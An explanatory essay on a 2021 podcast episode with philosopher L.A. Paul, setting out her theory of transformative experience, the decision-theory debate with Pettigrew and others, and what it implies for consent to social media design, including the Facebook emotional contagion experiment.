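# L.A. Paul on Your Undivided Attention: Transformative Experience and Technology

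## What is the episode, and who is speaking?

*Do You Want to Become a Vampire?* is episode 39 of *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast about technology that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin host for the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit. It came out on 12 August 2021 and lasts about 37 minutes. The guest is L.A. Paul, a Yale philosopher who studies choices that change the person making them. The title comes from her best-known example, in which Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire. The episode applies her work to social media. Its question is which preferences should count when you decide whether and how to use a technology, the ones you have now or the ones you will have as a user.

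A preference is one person's ranking of one option above another at a given time. You might prefer reading to watching television tonight and prefer the opposite tomorrow. Small changes like that cause no trouble, but the episode is about larger ones. Someone who has never posted a video may not care how many strangers would watch one. After two years and forty thousand followers, the same person may care about little else. If you asked both selves whether to become an influencer, the earlier one could easily say no and the later one yes.

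### The speakers

Harris comes from the industry he criticises. According to Tim Ferriss's 2019 podcast interview, *Tristan Harris*, he worked with the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford and then was chief executive of Apture, a company that Google bought. At Google he worked as a design ethicist. He quit because he felt he could change little from inside, according to Voices of VR's *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris*, and started Time Well Spent, a movement that got features into iPhones and Android phones for people who want to use them more deliberately.

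Raskin, who founded the Center with him, is a designer with a background in mathematics and physics. He sees those fields as closer to design than most people would. He told Poppe Guthrie in *Meet Aza Raskin* that design, too, is about asking why humans work the way they do.

Paul's first degree was in biology and chemistry. She tried two philosophy classes as a student and dropped both, as she told Tim Ferriss in *L.A. Paul*, an interview from February 2025. She still went on to a doctorate in philosophy at Princeton and built her reputation with work on causation, or what it is for one event to bring about another. *Causation: A User's Guide*, which she wrote with Ned Hall, won the American Philosophical Association's Sanders Book Prize.

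Before she had children, Paul told Ferriss, she tried to decide rationally whether to become a parent by working out what it would be like, but parenting books answered none of her questions. After she had children, she realized that she could not have worked it out beforehand, and that philosophers in her tradition never discussed the problem. She was frightened to take it up herself, because she was known as a serious philosopher of causation and time and was now going to talk about babies. She went on to write *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it and also changes your core preferences.

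Paul had addressed technology before 2021. Her CV lists a 2016 talk on artificial intelligence and the self to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences at the Vatican. It also lists a 2019 paper with Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who made the word "nudge" famous with the economist Richard Thaler. The paper discusses transformative experiences and preferences that an intervention itself produces, a topic very close to the episode's question.

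### From attention to preferences

The Center's older complaint is about social media's business model. Companies give their services away and earn their money from advertisers, so they compete for people's limited time. In a Goldman Sachs interview about *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary in which he appears, Harris said that users are the product and are worth more when they are "addicted, distracted, polarized, narcissistic, attention-seeking". He sees damage in many areas. The introduction to another interview with him, Collective Insights' *How Social Media and Ai Hijack Your Brain*, lists mental wellbeing, children's development, community and democracy.

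The companies measure engagement, which includes clicks, viewing time, replies and similar behaviour. If you watch a cooking video to the end and then write an angry comment, you have engaged twice, and the numbers are the same whether or not you enjoyed it. Platforms often tune their systems to raise these numbers. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who disclosed internal company documents in 2021, gave an example in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's talk *Can we trust tech* (2022). In 2018, she said, engineers at Facebook thought people were producing too little content. They knew that people post more when they get more comments, likes and reshares, so they set out to supply more of those. Nobody asked whether a system that counts reactions as success would also distribute different content. Six months passed before researchers in Europe heard from political parties,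 on the left and the right, about the change.

Haugen's example concerns what people saw and posted. It would hold even if nobody's preferences had changed, and the same is true of much of what critics call persuasive design. A nudge is a change in how someone presents options that steers a choice without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. A canteen manager who puts fruit at eye level and cake on a low shelf is nudging customers, who can still buy cake at the old price. Autoplay is similar because the next video starts unless you stop it.

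Suppose autoplay keeps you up until one when you meant to be asleep by eleven. You still prefer the sleep, and you will probably be annoyed in the morning. A critic can point out that the product has served you badly by your own standards. Now suppose that after a year on the platform you no longer mind the late nights, because keeping up with your followers has come to matter more to you than sleep. Whether anything has gone wrong now depends on which preferences we judge by, the ones you had when you opened the account or the ones you have now.

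On the episode's page, *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), the Center for Humane Technology's staff present the episode as raising the stakes, from technology that steers our time and attention to technology that transforms "who we are and what we want". The stakes are higher, but the claim also needs stronger evidence. Viewing logs can show that a design holds people's attention, but not, by themselves, that it has changed what those people want. Someone who watches for longer may be giving in to an old temptation or may have acquired a new taste, and the log looks the same in both cases.

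Even the older complaint met with some caution. In *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*, a podcast interview, the careers charity 80,000 Hours granted that Harris's case feels plausible but asked how strong the evidence for it is. People have worried about every new medium, often in ways that look silly later, as when Socrates thought writing would ruin our memory. But some worriers had a point. Historians think the printing press probably helped set off religious wars across Europe, and that radio helped Hitler and Stalin stay in power.

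### The conversation and its record

The Center's staff summarise the conversation as moving from Paul's theory to the ethics of design. It starts with experiences that change people's preferences, such as having a child, fighting in a war, embarking on a career, losing someone close or becoming a TikTok influencer. These experiences also change which choices people face later. The staff then turn to technology, which they call "fundamentally transformative" for individuals and societies, where others might speak only of persuasion or nudging. If they are right, there is a problem with the usual advice to respect what users want, because users may never have consciously chosen those wants and the product may have altered them. In the remaining takeaways, the staff discuss what informed consent could mean in that situation and offer two solutions, which they credit to the writers James Carse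 and Daniel Schmachtenberger.

The staff wrote all of this, in a short summary and six takeaways, without quoting Paul. There was once a transcript. In *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?*, spamandkimchi (2021), a user of the discussion site MetaFilter, linked to a PDF of it in October 2021 and quoted Raskin comparing the ethics review that psychologists face with the lack of any for engineers. The PDF no longer turns up in searches, so the Center's page is the main written account. Paul doesn't seem to have discussed the conversation publicly since. Her *In the News* lists dozens of her media appearances, including a Scottish film about extreme skiing, but not this one.

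The staff's takeaways are looser than Paul's theory. The first describes transformative experiences only by the change in preferences and omits the other half of her definition, the learning that only the experience itself makes possible. The staff also treat technology in general as transformative, but Paul uses the word much more sparingly. She told Ferriss that these experiences form "a special class", that most experiences fall outside it, and that an experience that transforms many people need not transform everyone.

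The only technological example in the staff's list, becoming an influencer, is also an extreme case, because it is a career with an income and an audience to lose. Most people who open a social media account want to see family photographs, and it takes further argument to show that this transforms them in anything like the way parenthood does.

### What came after

Neither the summary nor the takeaways mention AI. The podcast was originally about the attention economy, and Ferriss introduced it in 2019 as a programme about hidden designs with the power to "hijack our attention". Its scope later widened. The Center for Humane Technology's *Your Undivided Attention*, a later version of the podcast's page that features a conversation about Twitter recorded in April 2022, describes the subject as "emerging technologies" in general.

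Harris dates the turn to AI to January 2023, when he and Raskin both got calls from people inside AI laboratories, he told Nate Hagens in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026). By that summer, AI took up most of the Center for Humane Technology's list of media appearances, which included a talk called "The AI Dilemma" and coverage of a meeting between President Biden and AI experts. Harris still discussed social media, explaining to *The Economist* how AI worsens the ills that social media caused, according to a 2024 entry in the Center's *Press & Media*. In March 2026 the two hosts were still presenting the podcast, with an episode on *The AI Doc*, a new documentary that the Center urged its audience to see.

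Paul has also moved towards AI, though through academic work. Her CV lists a 2024 paper with Ilker Yildirim on what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can know. It also lists her as a member of a Yale task force on how AI will affect the university's research, scholarship and operations. She told Ferriss that she teaches computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophy students in a philosophy of mind class that covers questions such as whether a machine could be intelligent.

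In that interview, Paul spoke most clearly about AI when Ferriss asked where philosophy would matter most outside universities. She named bioethics and AI, and within AI the problem of value alignment, which she described as trying to design machines that respect human values even if they do not have any. She said this is hard to do in the middle of scientific and conceptual revolutions, when "we don't know what's coming down the pike". She called the situation transformative, referring to a whole society facing a future it cannot picture, and did not go on to say that chatbots or feeds change what their users want. She discussed parenthood, psychedelic drugs, severe disability and dementia at length. So, on the written record, the application to social media comes mostly from the Center.

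Her audience has grown well beyond philosophy. *The New Yorker* published a profile of her in December 2024 by Alice Gregory, who, at 31 and unable to decide whether to have a child, had approached Paul "in the spirit of self-help". Paul is also writing a book for general readers with the publisher Farrar, Straus and Giroux. *CV & Bio* lists themes that include how people construct a self and the fear of mental corruption. As an example of that fear, she told Ferriss that an atheist and a believer may each hesitate to enter fully into the other's perspective, in case it converts them into someone they do not now want to be. In February 2025 she expected the book to take two more years. As of December 2026, *Current Work* lists it as a still-untitled manuscript, along with the Uehiro Lectures she is preparing for Oxford in 2027.

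## Why does Paul think some choices defeat ordinary decision-making?

Most people would call Paul's first approach to parenthood sensible, and decision theorists have a formula for deciding that way. You list the possible outcomes of an act, judge how likely each one is and how much you would value it, then multiply and add up. The total is the act's expected utility:

EU(A) = sum of p(outcome) × u(outcome)

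Here p is the probability of an outcome if you do A, and u is its utility, a number for how much you value it. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

Say you are going for a walk and the chance of rain is 30 per cent. You value a dry walk without an umbrella at 10 and a soaking at 0. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance, so you value a walk with it at 8 in any weather. Leaving it at home scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so taking it is better. If the chance of rain falls to 10 per cent, leaving it at home scores 9 and becomes the better choice.

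Nobody makes big decisions this precisely, and Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, allows for rough values and incomplete lists of outcomes. But she argues that for some choices you can't assign even a rough u.

Paul's u is subjective value, her term for the value to you of living through the outcome. Bykvist (2015), in a review of her book also titled *Transformative Experience*, points out that this leaves out many other reasons for choosing. You might refuse to become a vampire because you think it immoral, or become a doctor to fight the illness that killed your sister. Paul grants that such choices can be rational, and directs her argument at people who choose by asking "what would it be like for me?"

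### The vampire's offer

In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul presents her best-known example, in which you have one chance to become a modern vampire. Modern vampires leave humans alone and drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. You would gain immortality, speed and strength, but you would be an undead monster living on blood. When you ask your friends and relatives for advice, you discover that they have all become vampires already. They say it is the best thing ever, mention new senses, and think you should do it too. When you ask for details, they reply that no human can understand it from a description and that you have to become a vampire to know.

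The formula needs a value for both human life and vampire life. You can value human life because you have lived one, but you have no value of your own for vampire life. You can't simply use your friends' opinion, because they formed it after they became vampires, when they already wanted what vampires want.

### The missing number

The gap in the formula comes from epistemic transformation, which is learning what something is like in a way that requires experiencing it. Paul explains it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a brilliant neuroscientist, has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour but has never seen any. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Jackson used the story to argue that the physical facts are not all the facts. Paul sets that dispute aside and uses the story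 to make a practical point about decisions. Before she leaves, Mary does not know what seeing red is like, so she does not know whether it will delight or terrify her, or how strongly, and she cannot put a value on leaving the room.

Paul thinks people without children are in Mary's position. Looking after a niece will teach you how to change a nappy, but it won't give you the hormonal changes (which fathers have too), the exhaustion or the sight of your own newborn. You may feel joy or, like many parents, have postnatal depression. The effects on the rest of your life are just as hard to foresee, including whether you will love your partner or your cat more or less. If you guessed the value of having a child correctly, Paul would call it luck.

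The argument applies equally to people who stay childless because they are sure they would hate parenthood. Paul also accepts its uncomfortable implication that if you want a child because of what you think having one will be like, and you cannot have one, your grief is not rational. She does not call the grief wrong or blameworthy. Still, this is a strong conclusion to draw from the claim that nobody can know the value of having a child beforehand.

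Decision theorists have rules for people who lack information, but these don't help here. Under maximin, you pick the act whose worst outcome is least bad, and under maximax, the one whose best outcome is best. You don't need probabilities for either rule, so you can use them on an unfamiliar menu if you know what good and bad seafood taste like. But you still need the utilities, u. If you have never tasted Vegemite or anything like it, you can list "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as a possible outcome without knowing how disgusting it would be.

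On Paul's view, having a child can still be a rational choice. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage from the 2014 book in which Paul rules out only a decision based on imagining what having your child would be like. People once had children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm, and you could still choose for reasons like these. But Paul warns that the experience itself may be so good or so bad that it outweighs them.

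### Two sets of values

Even if you knew every missing number, you would still have a problem if the experience also brought personal transformation, a change in your core preferences, values or sense of who you are. The formula takes only one set of values, u, but you would have one set before the change and another after it. To use invented figures, suppose that as a human you rate human life at 10 and vampire life at 2, but as a vampire you would rate human life at 1 and vampire life at 12. You should refuse the offer if you put your human values into the formula, but accept it if you put in your vampire values.

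The same may happen to real people. Paul mentions sociological evidence that having a child can change parents' preferences so that they value an outcome they would earlier have rated as bad.

In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) uses a comparison to explain why the happiness of people who have changed isn't a good enough reason to follow them. If everyone who had a frontal lobotomy seemed very content afterwards, you would hardly take that as a reason to have one. If the procedure itself produces the approval, the approval is not independent evidence that the procedure was right for you. Similarly, the vampires' testimony may be accurate about the person you would become, but you are making the choice while you are still human.

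The two kinds of transformation can occur separately. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches you something but doesn't change your core preferences. Conversely, Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who is choosing between police training and a conservation job. She already knows roughly what both jobs involve, so an oracle could not help her much. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves her little room to direct herself, but she expects it would teach her to value conformity more.

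### Choosing in order to find out

Paul wants to keep decision theory but change its inputs. In the 2014 book, as Bykvist explains, she proposes asking whether you want to discover what life as a vampire is like, rather than whether it would be good. A discovery can be worth having even if the life turns out to be bad, so you can value the discovery now without knowing how good that life would be. Paul calls this the value of revelation.

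In her 2019 reply, Paul puts more weight on the self. Choosing parenthood for the right reasons means choosing to discover who you will become, while refusing it means choosing to remain who you are, at least for now. Relatives who tell a childless couple that they would be happier with a baby may be right, but that doesn't show the couple chose badly, because the couple can prefer their present selves to happier ones.

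This describes well what is at stake, but it gives little help with choosing. Bykvist says that many people, himself included, do not care about discovery in this sense, and he doubts that this makes them irrational. Pettigrew objects that the decision hasn't really changed, since the only way to discover what parenthood is like is to become a parent. He argues that you would get the same life with the same unknown value, and Paul has merely told you to ignore that value. He sees no better reason to decide by the value of discovery alone than by another single value, such as moral value.

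Wanting to discover what a new life is like also does not settle the choice between two unfamiliar lives, such as becoming a parent and becoming a soldier, because both would reveal a great deal. Revelation does not resolve the conflict between your two sets of values either. Your present self decides whether the discovery is worth having, and the vampire's 12 plays no part. Perhaps that is unavoidable, since nobody else is there to choose, but it needs an argument.

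### Asking people who know

Many philosophers deny that the number is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman thinks that bringing up a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives you some evidence of what parenthood is like. Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar case for experiences such as babysitting. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look, even though you have no idea what you will see.

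Paul replies to Harman that if the earlier experience was similar enough, then Harman had already had the transformative experience, and parenthood was no longer transformative for her. This reply defends the theory but narrows its scope, because we can no longer assume that a first child is epistemically transformative for everyone. Paul says that people who look in the box because of others' reports are not choosing by what the experience is like. She also wants the values in a personal choice to be the chooser's own.

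Bykvist asks what makes an experience valuable to you. If it is valuable because you will like it, you need to know only that you will like it, and you can know that without knowing what the experience is like. He adds that Paul retreats in the afterword to her book, where she finds it more plausible that only some features of an experience matter to its value. You may already know those features. For example, someone who has gone without sleep and loved a vulnerable person may know enough about parenthood to give it a rough value.

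Real parents agree less than Paul's vampires do. In the pre-2015 research Paul cites, parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives than people without, and parents whose children had left home were about as satisfied as people who never had any. One study found higher satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. If people decided by these averages, Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, should stay childless. If the averages were reversed, Anne, who has always expected a child to make her miserable, should have one. Paul finds both choices bizarre because neither woman's own feelings about children play any part.

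Bykvist doesn't see what is bizarre about Sally. If she wants a child because she expects it to make her happy, and then learns that it probably won't, she is using evidence to pursue her own goal. He would worry only if she handed the decision to a social scientist. He seems right, although such broad averages may not be a good guide to Sally's own case.

By 2019 Paul had conceded that expert advice fills the gap in one sense, because it gives us information about values that we cannot get for ourselves. But it still does not give us understanding, which matters when the choice has serious downsides. A man blind from birth who gains sight may find it harder to get around, since he has spent a lifetime building skills that do not depend on seeing. Even if you tell him that green will be his favourite colour, he won't know what he would be giving up those skills for. That is a reason to want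 first-hand knowledge, but it doesn't show that choosing without it is irrational. Paul's better answer to the vampires is the lobotomy comparison, which depends on changed preferences rather than missing information.

### Treating your own values like the weather

Pettigrew and several other philosophers argue that you can treat uncertainty about your own utilities the way you treat uncertainty about rain when deciding whether to take an umbrella. In Pettigrew's example, which uses made-up figures, parenthood might be worth −12, 3 or 10 to you, and 30 per cent of parents give it the lowest value, 60 per cent the middle one and 10 per cent the highest. You adopt those shares as your probabilities, so the expected utility of becoming a parent is 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. If childless life is worth 0 to you on the same scale, you should narrowly prefer it. You can use this method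 without knowing what being a parent is like.

Paul accepts that you can do this calculation, but objects that you would be choosing inauthentically, with your future "determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew replies that he would consult other parents' ratings because they are evidence about what his own would be. That is quite different from copying your neighbours' moral opinions because you lack the courage to follow your own.

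Sarah Moss, another philosopher, criticises the quality of the evidence. About 0.7 per cent of people die in a given year, but you do not thereby know that a particular man of 35 has a 0.7 per cent chance of dying, because you have not ruled out that the figure for men of his age is different. Someone deciding whether to adopt has the same problem, since he must choose whether to look at all parents, adoptive parents, gay parents or parents with family nearby. Moss holds that probabilities give you a reason to act only if they amount to knowledge, and these do not.

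Pettigrew thinks such probabilities would fail even an easier test, because you could not be justified in believing them. He admits this makes things worse for his own side. But he observes that Moss's objection would also apply to a doctor whose treatment cured 98 per cent of trial patients and badly harmed 2 per cent, since her patient might belong to a group with different odds. Few people would call her irrational for prescribing the treatment. The doctor and the prospective parent would both benefit from better figures, and neither's problem is specific to transformative experience.

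### Giving weight to future selves

Even good probabilities don't settle Aneri's decision, because she still has two sets of values. Pettigrew had faced the same problem himself, struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt. He had watched friends become parents and start to value time with their children above time with him and others.

He compares a person to an organisation whose chief executive changes over time. The self in charge today decides on behalf of past, present and future selves. To value a possible life, you multiply the utility each self living that life would give it by that self's weight, then add the results, with the weights summing to 1. You then put this value into the ordinary formula, using your present probabilities.

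The vampire case shows how this works, using the invented figures again and leaving past selves out. Let w be the weight of your present self, so that the later self gets 1 − w. If you stay human, suppose your values stay the same:

Human life: 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10

Vampire life: 2w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 10w

Changing scores higher than staying human only if w is below 0.2, which means the vampire would have to count more than four times as much as your current self. With equal weights, changing scores 7, so you should stay human.

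Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives a similar example. Someone rates childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless. On this weighting the person should adopt, even though the present self prefers not to and has most of the weight. With these numbers, the present self would need almost 97 per cent of the weight for staying childless to score higher.

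The sum leaves out the vampire's low opinion of human life, the 1 in the invented figures, because each self values only the life it is actually living. Pettigrew has an example that makes this odd-sounding idea plausible. A cafeteria offers two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. Either way, you will end up preferring ice cream to sorbet, but you should obviously take the first menu and enjoy the sorbet.

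Pettigrew proposes some limits on w. He thinks you owe every self at least some weight, unless you find its values morally abhorrent. His example is someone who now finds meat-eating abhorrent and gives no weight to a past self who enjoyed it. By the same reasoning, a committed vegetarian might give the vampire no weight. You may owe more to a self who made sacrifices for you, or to one whom your decision will affect especially heavily. Beyond these duties, you may favour selves whose memories and values resemble yours, or divide the weight as equally as you can. The vampire's values are alien to you, which is a reason to give it less weight, but it will live with the decision for ever, which is a reason to give it more.

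Immortality raises a separate problem. Pettigrew assumes that the weights always sum to 1, which he considers harmless only when the possible lives contain the same number of selves. An immortal vampire has far more future selves than a human. Averaging over them gives the vampire's life no extra value for its length alone, but adding them up without averaging could let them outweigh anything your present self wants.

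The result also depends on whether a vampire's 12 and a human's 12 measure the same thing. Suppose vampires feel everything more intensely, and the right figure on your scale is 42. Becoming a vampire is then the better choice whenever w is below 0.8. With equal weights, it scores 22, against 10 for staying human. Pettigrew suggests ways of making the two scales comparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul doubts that such comparisons work, and research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that they are difficult.

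The best choice can also depend on how finely you describe the options. Pettigrew gives the example of adopting a girl called Sophie. At every stage, her parent would value being her parent at 2 overall, against 1 for not adopting, so adopting is the better choice. But the parent would also come to prize whichever temperament, introvert or extrovert, the evidence pointed to at the time, and to dislike the other. If you list the two temperaments as separate outcomes and give equal weight to the parent's selves at three different times, the value of adopting falls to 0 and not adopting is better. Pettigrew answers that one level of description must be the right one, and anyone using his method would have to find it.

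Paul's deepest objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that Pettigrew treats your future self like another person whose interests you weigh against your own. The original difficulty was whether you can see that self as you. Derek Parfit, a philosopher of personal identity, imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Someone who feels that way about becoming a vampire will want w close to 1, while someone who sees the vampire as herself with new tastes may set it much lower. Pettigrew allows both, as long as they respect what they owe their other selves. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and rating, choose differently, and both be rational.

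## Can users consent to a product that changes what they want?

Pettigrew's choosers at least decide for themselves. When a product changes people, a company has had a hand in it, and the company can defend itself by saying that its users signed up freely and like what they got. The episode casts doubt on both parts of that defence. The Center's staff don't set out the argument in steps, but their takeaways and Paul's theory together give something like this:

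1. Using the product changes people's core preferences.
2. Before they use it, they cannot foresee the change or know what living with it will be like.
3. Your consent shows that something is good for you only if you could judge beforehand what you were agreeing to.
4. Your satisfaction shows that something is good for you only if the thing did not itself produce the preferences you judge it by.
5. So neither users' consent beforehand nor their satisfaction afterwards shows that the product is good for them.

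The claim about foresight comes from Paul's theory, as does the warning about satisfaction, through the lobotomy comparison. The Center adds the claim that technology changes people this deeply. Its staff worry that designers may leave users with "little or no basis for deciding whether to use the technology".

The conclusion rules out two kinds of evidence that a product is good for its users, but it is not evidence that the product is bad for them.

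The claim about foresight is also weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nudging people towards a transformation works only if the results are somewhat predictable, at least across a population. A company that has watched millions of newcomers might know that a third of them will come to care about their follower counts. If it told you this before you joined, you could use that figure as a probability, as Pettigrew recommends. Paul would answer that you still wouldn't know what such a life is like. But the figure would give you a much better basis for deciding than the terms and conditions do.

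### Must people choose their preferences consciously?

The Center's staff also distrust users' preferences because people may never have consciously chosen them. But nobody decides to love their parents' cooking, for example, and if preferences had to be consciously chosen to deserve respect, very few would qualify.

According to Pettigrew, most liberal philosophers no longer expect people to be the sole authors of their goals, because everyone takes some goals from family, friends, society and the media. Many require only that people endorse their goals when they reflect on them and on how they came to have them. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, use the Center's word "agentic" but do not require conscious deliberation. They define agentic preferences as reasonably stable, autonomous and good for the person's well-being, and think people often acquire them by trying things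 and noticing how they feel. For example, a would-be astronaut who loves her astrochemistry course but keeps skipping the gym, and isn't upset about it, may learn that research on the ground suits her better.

By these standards, a taste you picked up from a feed could be as much your own as one you picked up from a friend. Pettigrew offers the Center a better complaint, based on power. He thinks a government should not shape its citizens' goals, for the same reason it should not put party propaganda in schools, and he suggests this may apply to any actor with very significant power over your life. Whether a social media company has that much power is debatable, but the objection doesn't depend on its users having consciously chosen preferences to lose.

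### When both designs please their users

Thaler and Sunstein hold that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off, as judged by themselves. Pettigrew explains that this is the judgement a person would make after the nudge if she had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits. For the nudge to pass, she must be glad that someone nudged her, not only glad of the choice she made. Otherwise the test would permit nudging people who would rather make their own mistakes.

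In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) finds many nudges easy to judge. Luke has heart disease and forgets his medicine, so his doctor texts him reminders. Ted wants to quit smoking but can't until the government puts grim pictures on cigarette packets. Both men wanted the result before the nudge. Mary's case is harder. By default she gets a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If the default had been an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that just as much. Her preference is endogenous, meaning the default produced the preference you would use to evaluate it. Since she would approve of either plan, her approval doesn't help anyone choose between them.

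Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that transformative decisions have the same problem, because people may be happy whichever way they choose. Their 2019 paper had already raised the difficulty, and Pettigrew illustrates it with a man who prefers his childless life until the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, even though the government steered him towards something he didn't want and changed what he wanted.

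The same thing could happen with a feed. Suppose a company has two designs for showing the same posts from the same friends. One puts long posts first and hides all the counts. The other keeps your follower count at the top of the screen and shows you every morning which of your posts did best. After a year with the first design, a new user named Dana would read a lot, seldom post and be glad she joined. After a year with the second, she would post daily, plan her weekends around what will get attention, and be equally glad she joined. Each Dana would call herself better off, even with all the facts and plenty of time to think, so both designs pass.

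The test rules out some designs, including any that would leave Dana miserable. But if both designs please their users, the company can pick the more profitable one and cite their approval. Sunstein accepts that in such cases you have to look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they choose actively. Paul and Sunstein also think that welfare might settle which design is better, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

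Mary's case also shows that the episode's argument doesn't depend on users being transformed. A health plan doesn't transform anyone, yet Mary's approval still doesn't help us judge the design that led to it. The doubt about satisfied users therefore applies whenever a design produces the preference people use to judge it, even if social media changes nobody as deeply as parenthood does.

Fabian and Dold object that relying on approval afterwards authorises manipulation. They give the example of a proposal to serve cafeteria customers on smaller plates, on the grounds that large plates distort their sense of how much they are taking. Customers were just as satisfied with the small plates, but nobody had established that they wanted smaller portions or were making a mistake. People may treat a plate's size as a cue to how much it is proper to eat, in which case the small plate adds a new influence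 without correcting an error.

Sunstein sees the danger, and quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. He replies that people's approval of where they have ended up still matters a great deal if we care about their subjective welfare. Their approval does matter as evidence about their welfare, but it isn't permission to change them.

### Asking before and after

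Pettigrew shows that requiring people's approval both before and after the nudge doesn't solve the problem. In his example, someone rates childless life at 120 and parenthood at 128. If he became a parent, he would rate parenthood at only 12 and childless life at 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after becoming a parent, yet it would make his life far worse by his own ratings. Similarly, you might join social media because it looks slightly better than staying out, enjoy your evenings much less than before, and still refuse to leave because losing touch with everyone there seems worse.

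Pettigrew's own test uses the weighted selves from his theory of choice. A nudge is legitimate only if the weighted total favours it both before and after. If the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and a childless life scores 120, so the nudge fails the test.

This test can also distinguish between Dana's two designs. Suppose, with invented figures, that before joining she rates a life of reading at 6 and a life of seeking followers at 4. After a year with either design, she would rate the life she then has at 8. Both before and after, she gives her current self's ratings three quarters of the weight.

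| | Reading | Seeking followers |
|---|---|---|
| Before joining | ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 8 = 6.5 | ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 8 = 5 |
| After a year | ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 8 = 7.5 | ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 8 = 7 |

The reading design wins both times, although the two later Danas are equally content. What she cared about before she joined breaks the tie.

Suppose the other design makes her want followers so much that she rates that life at 20. That design then scores 8 before and 16 after, and beats the reading design both times. With these figures, any rating above 14 would give the same result. So a company could pass the test by making its users want the product intensely enough, which is close to what the Center fears. Pettigrew's adoption case has the same feature. He introduces it as a nudge that seems illegitimate, but after assigning a value of 128 to the later parent's love for that life, he concludes that the government may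 go ahead.

In practice his standard is hard to meet. Anyone who nudges you must find out how much weight you give your other selves or, if you have never thought about it, have strong evidence of what you would decide. He suggests looking at what you say, what you have chosen before and what other people do. A platform has plenty of records of past choices, but it can learn little from clicks about how far you identify with the person you might become.

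### Ethics review and the Facebook experiment

Raskin's remarks in the episode concern consent beforehand. In *Episode 39*, spamandkimchi (2021) quotes him as saying that a psychologist who wants to give a questionnaire to 20 undergraduates must first satisfy an institutional review board, the committee that checks research on people at American universities. He says an engineer at Facebook, Twitter or TikTok can change whose posts people see, the emotional tone of those posts and which news they read, and "there is no process that you have to go through".

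The best-known case combines the two settings. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments, one reducing positive posts and the other negative posts. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time someone in an experimental group loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the person. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

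When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, so small that only an enormous sample could detect it. People also wrote about 3 per cent less when they saw fewer positive posts and 0.3 per cent less when they saw fewer negative ones.

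None of the participants agreed to this experiment in particular. Kramer and his colleagues counted acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts when opening an account, as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the three worked, decided that its review programme did not cover the project because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to follow the federal rules on human research, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

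*Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* (2021) cites one scholar who finds the experiment acceptable and urges scientists to run more like it, and another who opposes this.

The case supports Raskin's point about procedure. Kramer and his colleagues describe the experiment as one of the tests Facebook runs as it continually develops its ranking algorithm. If they had never published it, the same change to users' feeds would have been ordinary product work, and the journal would not have questioned it.

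It gives much less support to the episode's larger argument. The experiment measured the words people used during one week, and a slightly gloomier update doesn't show that anyone's preferences have changed. Review would not make transformative consent possible either. A board can insist that participants are told the risks and can leave, but if Paul is right, no information sheet can convey what it is like to be the person the product will turn you into. Even in ordinary experiments, researchers can act in good faith and satisfy a committee while problems with consent remain, according to *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments* (2025). A board can add an outsider's judgement of the likely harm, which doesn't depend on the user's consent or later approval.

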